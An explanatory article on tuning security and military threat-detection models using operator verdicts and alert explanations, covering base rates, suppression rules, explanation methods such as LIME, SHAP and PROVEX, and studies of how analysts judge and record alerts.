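# Using explanations and operator feedback to tune threat-detection models in service

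## Threat-detection models and the settings people can change

Threat-detection models are computer programs that scan a stream of data for signs of attack or intrusion. Companies run them on network logs, guards on camera feeds, and armed forces on radar and satellite data. A person reviews much of what the program flags and decides whether the danger is real. Engineers can use these decisions to learn about the program's mistakes and change it while it stays in service. A recurring difficulty is that people judge only what the program flags, so their corrections reveal false alarms far more readily than missed threats.

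### From data to alerts

The program, or detector, works on events, such as a login, a network connection or a second of video. For each event it takes a set of measurements, called features, such as the number of failed logins in the past half hour. It uses the features to compute a score, which is higher for more suspicious events. A threshold determines which scores produce alerts. If the threshold is 0.8, an event that scores 0.83 produces an alert and one that scores 0.79 does not.

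An operator is the person who judges alerts, usually called an analyst in a computer-security team. The operator records a verdict of threat, not a threat, or unknown. The screen may show an explanation alongside the alert, which is information about why the event received its score. Software can compute explanations in several ways.

Detectors differ in how they produce a score. Some learn from past events that people have labelled as threats or as harmless. Training adjusts the detector so that its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. Such a detector does well on attacks that resemble its examples but may give a low score to attacks that do not.

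An anomaly detector needs no examples of threats. It builds a baseline of normal activity and scores each event by its distance from that baseline. This lets it catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it will also flag harmless new activity, such as the first night of a new backup job. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that a method that only looks for departures from normal cannot tell a new threat from a new but harmless event. In practice, the operator often has to make that distinction.

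The oldest kind of detector is a hand-written rule, which involves no learning. It effectively has two scores, match and no match.

### Error rates and the rarity of threats

Three ratios describe how well a detector performs. The definitions are standard ones, as in *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate intrusion detection in industrial systems:

- Detection rate (also called recall): the share of all threats that raise an alert.
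- False alarm rate: the share of all harmless events that raise an alert.
- Precision: the share of all alerts that are real threats.

The second and third are easy to confuse. For example, a detector might process 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are threats. It catches 90% of the threats and flags only 0.1% of the harmless events.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 9 | 1 | 10 |
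| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The operators receive about 1,009 alerts, and 9 of them are real. Precision is 0.9%. At five minutes an alert, the day's queue would take 84 hours of work. With *p* for the share of events that are threats, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

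Because *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching all ten threats instead of nine would raise precision only to about 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 111,000 harmless events.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated how false alarms affect a detector at a small computer installation that produced 1,000,000 log records a day, with two intrusions of ten records each. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that caught 70% would have 58% genuine alarms. The same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events. Axelsson doubted that real systems could reach a false alarm rate that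 low. He also believed, though he had not measured it, that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 115 million network alerts from the security team of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The team's tools raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the detector matched the activity it was built to detect, but the organisation had a good reason for that activity, such as keeping an old version of Java for a legacy system. These figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, so the exact shares will not apply to a bank or a military base.

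Benign triggers still matter for tuning. They are false alarms in the sense that the activity is harmless, but the detector has made no technical error, so the fix is a local exception rather than a better model of attacks. Yang and colleagues also found that 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts. If an attack leaves no trace in the features, adjusting the detector won't catch it, and the team needs another source of data.

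### What people can tune

People can change five things, listed from the lightest intervention to the heaviest: the threshold, the suppression rules and filters, the weights on features or component detectors, the baseline of normal activity, and the parameters of a neural network.

The threshold is a single number that an operator can change or restore within seconds. Raising it removes both false alarms and true alerts. Suppose that in the example above a higher threshold cuts the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% and the detection rate from 90% to 70%. The operators now get 107 alerts, 7 of them real, so precision rises from 0.9% to 6.5%, but the detector misses three threats a day instead of one. Engineers plot detection rate against false alarm rate as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from a detector that flags nothing to one that flags everything. Changing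 the threshold only moves the detector along this curve, so improving the curve requires changing the scores.

Suppression rules and filters are more selective, silencing only alerts that match a given description. In Sigma, a widely used public format for detection rules, the author of an exception writes a second condition and changes the rule to "selection and not filter". In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) describe a rule that raised an alert whenever someone deleted or disabled certain scheduled Windows tasks, including those of the antivirus program Defender. Every Defender upgrade set off the rule by deleting and recreating Defender's tasks. A maintainer excluded machine accounts, whose names end in a dollar sign, and the false alerts stopped.

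The fix was sensible, but by default it was also permanent. Over nine years of revisions to the public Sigma collection, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 that added exclusions and 304 that removed them. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. They suggest this is because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it firing. Attackers could easily use some of these gaps. Of the exclusions that name a file path, 64.1% would cover any program with the right filename, and the attacker would need no special privileges. The collection serves many organisations, so these figures don't describe any single security team, which might remove its own exclusions more or less often.

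A filter can also sit after the detector and discard some of its alerts. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish this from tuning because the detector itself doesn't change. The filter's designer limits the share of real threats it may discard, typically to under 2% in production systems, and then suppresses as many alerts as possible within that limit. Throttling, a milder measure, caps repeated alerts from the same rule. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules without throttling cause analysts significantly more work, as do rules written broadly in the hope of wider coverage. The study treats how broadly to write a rule as a trade-off between specificity and coverage.

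People can also change a detector's weights. Many detectors multiply each piece of evidence, or the output of each smaller detector, by a weight and add the results. Suppose an event scores 0.8 for unusual user behaviour and 0.2 for the importance of the machine involved. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 0.62; with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.44. If the threshold is 0.5, only the first pair of weights produces an alert. Unlike an exclusion, a new weight changes the score of every event for which that evidence is present, including events that no operator had in mind.

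Changing the baseline changes what counts as normal. If a base starts to receive deliveries at night, an anomaly detector should stop flagging night-time lorries, but it will do so only if its baseline includes the new pattern. Some detectors update the baseline continuously from incoming data. This saves labour, but activity can then become "normal" merely by happening often.

The most consequential change is to the parameters of a neural network, the internal numbers, often millions of them, that turn raw input into a score. Engineers change them by training the network on new examples rather than setting them by hand. Every score the network produces may shift, so correcting the scores for one kind of event can make those for another less accurate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), if machine learning changes the operating state of a weapon system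 that falls under the Pentagon's autonomy directive, the system must go through testing and evaluation again.

### Drift

Even a well-tuned detector becomes less accurate over time if nobody adjusts it, because organisations install software and change their working hours, and attackers change their methods. Changes in normal activity or in threats that make an older model less accurate are called drift. A shift in normal activity tends to cause a burst of false alarms, which operators notice at once, whereas a shift in threats is harder to notice because the detector tends to raise no alert for the new attacks.

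In the Sigma collection, the median age of a rule when someone added an exclusion was 492 days, so tuning was not limited to fixing early problems in new rules.

Software can watch for drift by tracking statistics of the detector's output. Ndichu and colleagues list three common methods. Adaptive windowing compares recent values with older ones and drops the old data when the averages differ by more than chance would explain. The Page–Hinkley test adds up deviations from the running average and raises a signal when the sum grows too large. The drift detection method tracks the detector's error rate, which can't be calculated without verdicts. Any of the three can trigger retraining. Drift also affects how engineers should test a detector. If they split old and new events at random between training and test sets, the detector trains on some events that happened after those it is tested on,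 and its results look better than they will be in service.

### Once round the loop: DAART

In the feedback loop, verdicts change the detector, which then raises different alerts, and those alerts lead to new verdicts. *Towards an Explainable Threat Detection Tool* (Smith-Renner, Rua and Colony, 2019) describes a system built around this loop, DAART (Detection of Anomalous Activity in Real Time). The US Air Force Research Laboratory paid for the work. The intended users were guards at forward military bases, where nobody knows at the outset what normal activity looks like.

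DAART takes in video, audio, radar and other sensor data. A neural network trained only on normal data extracts the features. It compresses each input into a short list of numbers, rebuilds the input from that list, and then compresses the rebuilt version again. The size of the difference between the two lists serves as an anomaly score, which is low for familiar scenes and higher for unfamiliar ones because the network reconstructs them poorly.

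The operator first defines a scope, a filter that restricts the search to particular sensors and conditions at the site. DAART builds its baseline for the data in that scope as a probability distribution over the features and updates it whenever new sensor data arrive. It computes a "strangeness" value for each type of sensor and merges the values into one. If the combined value exceeds the strangeness threshold, which the operator can adjust, DAART shows an alert with a video clip, a time stamp and a chart of strangeness against earlier readings.

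The operator then either presses "Not a threat" or picks a threat class, such as smoke bomb. These verdicts train a second component, a classifier that separates threatening anomalies from harmless ones. The baseline changes only with the sensor data. If a guard rejects an alert about a delivery lorry, the classifier learns that such anomalies are harmless, but the lorry still counts as an anomaly until enough lorries have come through the gate. The effect of a verdict in a given system depends on which component it reaches.

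Smith-Renner and colleagues thought the strangeness chart explained too little and proposed more detailed explanations. A box would mark the part of the image responsible for the alert. The operator would see a normal scene alongside for comparison, either the most similar real one on record or a synthetic one the network generates with the anomaly removed. The screen would also show the system's confidence, the alternative classes and the clusters of past anomalies. Operators could correct the system through the same display, for instance by merging two clusters that represent one kind of threat.

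To find out which of these explanations help, the team proposed a crowdsourced study in which volunteers would look for suspicious behaviour on a street corner, or for aggressive moves in a replayed video game, with different explanations on screen. The paper reported no results from such a study, so DAART clearly shows how the parts fit together but provides no evidence that explanations improve the verdicts.

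### In the loop and on the loop

Smith-Renner and colleagues call DAART a human-in-the-loop system. The phrase has at least two meanings, and they have little to do with each other.

In one sense, "human in the loop" describes who controls an action, and means that nothing happens until a person approves it. "Human on the loop" means that the system acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch, based on whether the action goes ahead when the person does nothing. A compulsory sign-off is still a gate even if the person signs everything without reading it, so Baum and Laux do not treat the label "human in the loop" as proof of real oversight.

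Military usage is similar. Under the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a semi-autonomous or "in the loop" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an operator "on the loop" can monitor the weapon and halt it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The category depends on how people operate the weapon as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission with only supervision, but which its maker said in 2023 waits for an operator's decision before it strikes. Choosing between the two arrangements is hardest when the decision window, the time in which action is still useful, is very short, as in the space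 and missile threat system for which the Pentagon issued a request in 2026.

Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" for a person who supplies training labels. DAART fits this sense, because the guard's verdicts improve the classifier and the paper describes no automatic response that waits for approval. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that learning loops of this sort "are not designed to provide oversight", and they advise readers who meet the phrase to ask whether the person acts during training or during the decision. This advice is sound, because a label may change how the detector scores later events but does not stop the current action. Wilson and colleagues also say that such learning systems are nowhere near use in consequential settings. That looks too strong for computer security, where Ndichu and colleagues list alert filters that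 learn from analysts' decisions and that researchers have tried in working security teams.

One person can hold both roles by clicking "Not a threat", if that click cancels a response and also enters the training data. A third role is choosing settings in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which is too fast for any driver to veto. A person who can set its sensitivity beforehand, and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves, still has a form of control over it. Similarly, an operator who moves an alert threshold determines in advance which events will reach a person at all.

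## Choosing which explanation to show with an alert

An explanation helps the operator judge an alert and affects how specifically they can correct the model. A guard who sees only a score of 0.83 can accept or reject the alert. If the screen shows "vehicle at the gate at 02:10" as the main reason, the guard can reply that deliveries now come at night, which gives an engineer something specific to change.

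### Kinds of explanation

Most of the examples below concern an alert on a burst of failed remote logins.

| Explanation | Example | Correction it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked features | Failed logins first, inbound connections second | "Failed logins matter less on this machine": lower a weight |
| LIME or SHAP attribution | Failed logins added 0.45 to the score, inbound connections 0.35 | "That is too much": reduce one feature's share |
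| Nearest normal example | The most similar harmless half-hour on record | "These are the same activity": add the event to the baseline |
| Counterfactual | With fewer than 30 failed logins there would have been no alert | "30 is too low here": move a limit |
| Readable rule | Alert on more than 50 connection attempts in a second | Edit the number or add an exception |
| Highlighted part of an image or event graph | A box round a swaying tree, or a marked link between two programs | "Ignore this area" or "this program may start that one" |
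| Written account from a language model | "Someone is probably guessing the administrator's password" | Correct a fact: "That was our own password audit" |

Adding a normal example mainly affects events that resemble it, so it changes fewer scores than lowering a weight does. Correcting a written explanation changes nothing in the detector until someone turns the correction into a weight, a rule or a label. A counterfactual, which describes a small change to the event that would have prevented the alert, needs particular care. It shows the operator the quickest way to silence the alert, but doing so may also silence real attacks of the same size.

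*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) cautions that LIME and SHAP show associations inside a trained model but do not by themselves establish causes. For example, an operator may agree that 59 failed logins are unusual and still not know whether an attacker or a broken script produced them.

### How LIME and SHAP divide up a score

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does not need access to the detector's internals. It makes hundreds of altered copies of the event, for instance by setting some features to zero, and runs the detector on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the resulting scores, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients of that sum as the explanation.

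SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides a model's score among its features, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose an average event scores 0.1. For one event, knowing only the failed logins raises the score to 0.3, knowing only the inbound connections raises it to 0.2, and knowing both raises it to 0.9. Failed logins therefore add 0.2 if they come first and 0.7 if they come second, an average of 0.45. Inbound connections add 0.1 or 0.6, an average of 0.35. The two shares sum to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

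In general, with *v*(*S*) for the score when only the features in the set *S* are known,

share of feature *i* = average of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)] over all orders of the features,

where *S* holds the features that come before *i*. With 23 features there are about 8.4 million possible sets, so SHAP software usually samples them or uses a shortcut for one type of model. TreeSHAP is the shortcut for decision trees.

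LIME's coefficients can mislead when the score measures how unusual an event is. A coefficient measures how fast the score changes with a feature, whereas the operator wants to know how much the feature contributes to the score. In *ACE*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2019) give the example of a feature with a coefficient of about 0.01 and a value of 1,000. The coefficient looks negligible, but the feature contributes 10 to a score of 50. Their method, also called ACE, multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value. They tested it on the four Android malware samples with the highest anomaly scores by reversing the ten yes-or-no features that each method ranked highest. Reversing ACE's ten lowered all four scores, while reversing LIME's ten raised them by more than reversing ten random features did. The test used only four samples, and the team had to adapt LIME from classification to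 anomaly scores.

ACE also found an alert with two causes. The largest contributor was an unusually long connection, which was harmless, but other high-ranking features led the team to a port scan (a search for open entry points) that nobody had labelled. An operator who read only the first line of the explanation might have pressed "not a threat", and a detector trained on that feedback could have learned to overlook scans.

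### Sequential feature explanation, step by step

A sequential feature explanation is an ordered list of the features an operator should look at. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) proposed the method. Siddiqui, Stokes and colleagues adapted it at Microsoft for isolation forests, a type of anomaly detector, in *Detecting Cyber Attacks Using Anomaly Detection with Explanations and Expert Feedback* (2019). They collected two weeks of data from more than two million computers and excluded the servers. For each remaining computer, they counted 23 kinds of activity, such as failed logins and remote-desktop connections, in every half-hour, which gave about 300 million records.

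An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees. To grow a tree, the software picks a feature and a cut-off at random, splits the records into those above and those below, and keeps splitting each part the same way until every record is alone. An unusual record tends to end up alone after only a few splits because few other records share its values. To score a record, the forest runs it down every tree and averages its depth, which is the number of tests it goes through in a tree. A low average depth means the record is unusual. The Microsoft forest had 500 trees, each grown from 10,000 records.

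The usual conversion to a score that rises with unusualness is

score = 2^(−average depth / *c*)

where *c* is the depth expected of a typical record. For trees of 10,000 records *c* is about 17.6. A record with that depth scores 0.5, and one that needs only 4.5 tests scores about 0.84.

To explain a score, the software must calculate what the score would be with only some of the features. When a test uses an included feature, the software follows the branch that matches the record's value. When the feature is left out, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training records that took it. Suppose the first test in a small tree is "more than 150 inbound connections?" Of 100 training records, one passed and ended at depth 1. The other 99 went into a branch where the record under review would end at depth 8. That record has 368 connections, so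 its depth is 1 when the feature is included. When the feature is left out, its depth is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 7.93, and the record looks ordinary in this tree.

The software then builds the list greedily:

1. It calculates the average depth with each of the 23 features known by itself, and puts the feature with the lowest depth first.
2. It keeps that feature, tries each of the other 22 alongside it, and adds the one that gives the lowest depth for the pair.
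3. It repeats this with the remaining 21, and so on until the list is as long as the operator wants.

Greedily choosing three features takes 23 + 22 + 21 = 66 calculations, while checking every possible trio would take 1,771. However, the greedy search can miss two features that look normal separately but strange together.

One of the Microsoft alerts came from a real brute-force attempt, in which an attacker tries password after password over remote desktop. Its explanation was:

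| Feature added | Value | Score with the features so far |
|---|---|---|
| Failed network logins | 59 | 0.54 |
| Inbound remote-desktop connections | 368 | 1.13 |
| Distinct destination addresses | 11 | 1.17 |

The failed logins alone look only mildly unusual, but adding the connections more than doubles the score. An analyst who sees the two together has a good idea of what to investigate. The third feature adds little. In a second brute-force alert it was a single destination address, which few people would find odd, so a screen that always shows three reasons may include one that doesn't help. The standard formula cannot produce a score above 1, yet these alerts have totals of 1.24, and Siddiqui and colleagues do not explain why, so the order of the features is more reliable than the size of the scores.

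*Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* measures the quality of a list by how many features an analyst must see before recognising the anomaly, with fewer being better. This measure applies to real anomalies. According to the paper, showing features one at a time may not help the analyst clear normal events any faster. That is a serious limitation, since most alerts in a typical queue are harmless.

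### Four tests of an explanation

An explanation can look sensible and still misrepresent the detector. Researchers check for this with four main tests:

- Faithfulness: if the software removes the features that the explanation ranks highest, the score should fall sharply.
- Stability: the explanation should stay much the same when the software runs again, or when the event changes slightly.
- Agreement: different methods should pick out similar features for the same alert.
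- Speed: the explanation should arrive before the operator has to decide.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) tested six methods on four neural networks, of which two detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds flaws in source code. Three of the methods read the network's internal parameters. Plain gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. Integrated gradients add up these responses along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. The other three, LIME, SHAP and a security-specific method called LEMNA, only query the network. The table gives averages over the four networks.

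| Method | Score left as top features go (lower is better) | Overlap of top features between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

LIME's overlap of 0.353 means that only about a third of the top features stayed the same when the team reran it on the same file. Two analysts tuning the model from the same alert could therefore correct different features. The methods also disagreed. For one piece of faulty code, integrated gradients highlighted a command as a reason for the detection, while LIME marked the same command as evidence against it.

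Warnecke and colleagues also found that explanation methods without access to the network's parameters can fail on harmless files. These methods change a file's features until the detector's verdict changes, but random changes seldom make a harmless app look malicious. In one Android collection, only 31% of the harmless apps met the team's minimum standard for a usable explanation, and SHAP returned all zeros for one of them. The team recommends integrated gradients or LRP where the network's parameters are available, and LIME where they are not.

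More recent work on network traffic complicates that advice. LIME's altered copies can describe traffic that cannot exist, such as a connection whose shortest packet is longer than its longest. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) used four public datasets to compare the ordinary versions of four explanation methods with versions that keep to declared traffic rules, or at least start from realistic reference records. In 6 of 12 combinations of detector and dataset, ordinary LIME gave the same top features every time. With copies that followed the rules, the overlap fell to between 0.39 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.575. The perfect overlap had depended on how LIME made its copies and did not guarantee that the explanation was sound.

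Faithfulness, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured as the correlation between a feature's rank and the effect of replacing it, also changed. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 cases, and its average on the neural networks fell from 0.28 to −0.07. SHAP had the highest average in both versions, at 0.63 and 0.62, although it came last for faithfulness in Warnecke's study. The two teams used different detectors, data and measures, and SHAP has several implementations, some of which give identical results on every run. A published ranking is therefore a poor guide to which method will suit a given detector, and a security team should run the tests on its own detector.

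The 2026 study tested how stable explanations are when the event changes. It altered traffic records to fool the detector, repaired any rule violations, and compared the explanations before and after. The best method, a rule-aware version of DeepLIFT (which compares the network's response with its response to a reference input), kept an average similarity of 0.452, where 1 would mean no change. Ordinary variation should alter explanations less than these deliberately hostile changes did, though an attacker who targets the explanation itself could alter it more.

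Agreement between methods was low. The comparisons on each dataset covered 66 pairs of detector and explanation-method combinations. The average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, and two top-five feature lists had roughly two features in common. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between detectors, but on one dataset LIME and SHAP gave slightly opposed rankings (correlation −0.137) for the same neural network.

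The time needed to explain a day's alerts depends on the method and the number of alerts. The rule-aware DeepLIFT took 6.7 milliseconds per explanation and integrated gradients 55, against about 1.7 seconds for LIME and 0.25 to 2 seconds for SHAP. Any of these is fast enough for a thousand alerts a day. But the supercomputing centre in Yang and colleagues' study received 134,000 alerts on its busiest days, and LIME would need about 63 hours of computing to explain one such day's alerts. A team with that many alerts would have to add machines or explain only the highest-scoring ones. The Microsoft team explained only its top 1,000, which took about an hour.

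### PROVEX and alerts from event graphs

A list of features explains an alert poorly when the suspicious behavior is a chain of events. Some detectors therefore represent a computer's activity as a graph in which programs, files and network addresses are points, and each action, such as a program opening a file, is a link between two of them. KAIROS, one such detector, uses a neural network to predict the type of each new action from earlier activity, and gives the action a higher anomaly score when the prediction is worse.

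Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, added explanations to KAIROS. For each 15-minute window in an alert, their software selects the 25 worst-predicted events. It then searches for a small set of links that is enough to keep the anomaly score high, and ranks them by importance. They tried it on a recorded attack from a US defence research programme, in which an intruder made a web server launch a command shell. To check the ranking, they removed one link at a time and ran the detector again:

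| Link removed | Importance | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell acts on a library file | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell connects to an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Login service writes to a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |

Each row of this test amounts to a counterfactual, though PROVEX does not generate counterfactuals itself. For example, the detector would have raised no alert if the web server had not started a shell. The explanations also did well on faithfulness. Removing all the highlighted links cut the model's probability by 0.82, and keeping only those links left it within 0.15 of the original.

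This evidence comes from one attack on one machine. Dhanuka and Rastogi noticed that standard methods could pick different links when their starting values changed slightly. To reduce this variation, they added a method that averages over many possible selections, but they give no stability figures. Explaining one event takes 3 to 5 seconds, and explaining a whole alert can take tens of seconds, so they regard PROVEX as a tool for investigation after the alert. No analysts have tested it in a formal study.

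PROVEX also produced a faithful explanation of a false alarm, pointing to a rare but harmless maintenance job. An analyst could recognise the mistake from the highlighted links, but PROVEX cannot feed the correction back to KAIROS. The paper leaves that to future work.

### What analysts ask for and what they use

Analysts often want something other than a faithful account of the model. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts. The survey included pictures of mock dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. They then interviewed 24 analysts: 9 who do the first sorting of alerts, 11 who investigate incidents and 4 who hunt for hidden threats or hold senior posts.

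When an alert first arrives, the interviewees wanted a short summary, the evidence (such as a known malicious address) and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using feature graphs or uncertainty figures at that stage, and one said that analysts don't read long explanations while sorting alerts. Analysts doing deeper investigations wanted a timeline connecting related alerts, and the most senior wanted details of the model. Nearly everyone wanted local context, such as whether the user had ever opened that file at that hour. These findings are mostly qualitative and come from volunteers, some of whom were recruited through other participants.

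Participants were also willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and well supported. Designers should treat this as a warning, because an explanation can be popular without making verdicts more accurate. Rastogi and colleagues do report that explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, but they don't say how many people took part in that trial and give few details of how they ran it. Participants' preferences can't show whether explanations improve fast decisions.

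A language model can write the summary and context that analysts ask for, and the interviewees saw some explanations written by one. However, a fluent explanation may include things that are not in the data. The study's example of a narrative explanation, which it presents as one to follow, has this fault. The example describes "brute-force access", although its three log lines show only one failed password. It also classifies the sequence under the Windows command shell, although the lines clearly come from a Unix-type machine. An operator who trusted the text would record a wrong reason alongside the verdict.

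In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) interviewed ten people from one security centre about LIME and SHAP. Each person saw an alert from a readable rule, which fired when one address sent more than 50 connection requests in a second, and a similar alert from a neural network. They saw the network's alert without an explanation, with LIME's top three features, and with SHAP's top three. The participants found the rule easy to understand but rigid. They didn't think either kind of alert was faster to analyse, though nobody timed them. One said they would never have thought to check some of the features that LIME and SHAP pointed to. Several wanted to know more about the model as a whole, which surprised the researchers, who had expected to hide such details. Participants also asked for examples of similar attacks to compare with the alert.

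An analyst can see the number 50 in the rule and change it. Eriksson and Grov report that participants were unsure how they could influence the network's future predictions, even when shown a list of the most important features.

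## Recording verdicts that a model can learn from

At a minimum, an operator can mark a harmless alert by clicking "false alarm". Software can then add the event to the training data as a harmless example, but the click doesn't show why the event was harmless or whether the same activity would be harmless on another machine. The verdict is much more useful if the operator also records a few details while the evidence is still on screen.

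### What to record

Suppose a server starts connecting to dozens of other machines at 02:40 on a Tuesday, and the detector scores this activity 0.83. The operator finds that the server is installing scheduled software updates. The operator could click "false alarm" or write "harmless because this machine runs scheduled patching", and the two records would allow different changes to the detector.

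| Setting | "False alarm" | "Harmless because this machine runs scheduled patching" |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One more false alarm at 0.83 | The same, with a hint that an exception would work better |
| Rules and filters | No safe basis for an exception | An exception for this server in its patching hours |
| Weights | Lower scores for similar events, whatever their cause | A new feature, "inside a patching window", with its own weight |
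| Baseline | Bursts of connections become slightly more normal everywhere | They become normal for this server at this hour |
| Neural network | One harmless example | One harmless example that includes the patching window |

The operator also needs to state how widely the reason applies. A network of 500 machines runs for 84,000 machine-hours a week. An exception for one server on Tuesdays from 02:00 to 04:00 covers two machine-hours, while an exception for the patching program on every machine covers all 84,000. An end date helps too, because nobody is responsible for removing an exception after it has been added to deal with noise. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that to remove one, a maintainer has to know what it was for, whether the circumstances still hold and whether anything now depends on it.

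The form should offer "unknown" so that an operator who runs out of time doesn't have to guess. Ndichu and colleagues count alerts without a decision separately and distinguish the analyst's label from the true one. Even a definite "harmless" can mean either that somebody confirmed a harmless cause or only that nobody found anything wrong. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), a study of searching computer memory for traces of attack, addresses a similar problem by recording how difficult each example is to label.

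*HESP* (2026) defines a verdict as the cause of the alert together with the evidence for it. The evidence matters because one symptom can have several causes. In the paper's example, a burst of failed logins and web errors looks like an attacker trying stolen passwords, but it could also come from an authorised scan or an administration page left open to the public. Looking up the source address in a database of known threats gives the same result for three of the possible causes, while reading the page's configuration immediately confirms or rules out one of them. If the record lists the checks, a colleague can see which causes the operator ruled out.

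Dismissals need this most, since they end the investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five ways of using a language model to judge alerts. In four of them, the model found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Software can do some of the recording. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security centre that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts the report, while the analyst makes the decision.

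The software should also save the detector's version, the threshold, the score and the explanation the operator saw. The verdict on the event stays valid after the detector is updated, but a complaint that "failed logins count for too much" applies only to the version that produced the score. The operator can also state their confidence, so that engineers can give doubtful verdicts less weight or ask for a second opinion.

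### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Operators often give a poor reason for a correct verdict. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a test of 12 full-time analysts at a security centre in the German-speaking countries. The researchers built six cases from the centre's past alerts and gave the analysts their usual tools and 30 minutes for all six. The analysts decided whether each alarm was true or false and wrote why, and three reviewers judged their reasons.

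| Case | Answer | Right verdicts (of 12) | Right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic allowed by a firewall rule | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | Threat | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions over Wi-Fi | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined malicious script | Threat | 10 | 4 |

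The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, but the paper counts only 22 of those 60 as having a correct reason. (Its figures for the separate cases add up to 23.) The analysts did best on the scheduled scan, which resembles the patching example, because the asset database identified the scanning machine.

The developer case shows how a wrong reason could do harm. One analyst correctly called it a false alarm but gave the reason as "download Ubuntu". This centre treats such downloads as real threats because they can hide malicious activity. If an engineer had turned that reason into an exception, it would have silenced alerts the centre wanted, so clicking "false alarm" without giving a reason would have been safer.

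Analysts' confidence and experience did not reliably predict whether they gave good reasons. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons, while another who rated their own ability as low gave several good ones. A team that weights verdicts by confidence should first check whether its confident operators are right more often.

Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. A form could show the machine's role and recent changes next to the box where the analyst enters a reason. It could also list common causes, although hurried operators may pick the first plausible one. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The reviewers didn't always agree, and one considered "developer test", the only accepted reason in the developer case,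 too vague. The study covered 12 people from one centre, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Choosing which events to label

Operators have to judge the alerts in their queue anyway, but a team can also pick events for what their verdicts would teach the detector. Researchers call this active learning, and *DQS* (2025) uses the term "query budget" for the number of events a person is willing to label at a time. The main ways of spending the budget are:

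| Events chosen | What the verdicts teach | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | Which confident alerts are false alarms | Many near-copies, and nothing about missed threats |
| Most uncertain | Where to draw the line between threats and harmless events | Attacks that the detector confidently scores as harmless stay hidden |
| Varied | What kinds of activity exist that nobody has judged | Many odd but unimportant events |
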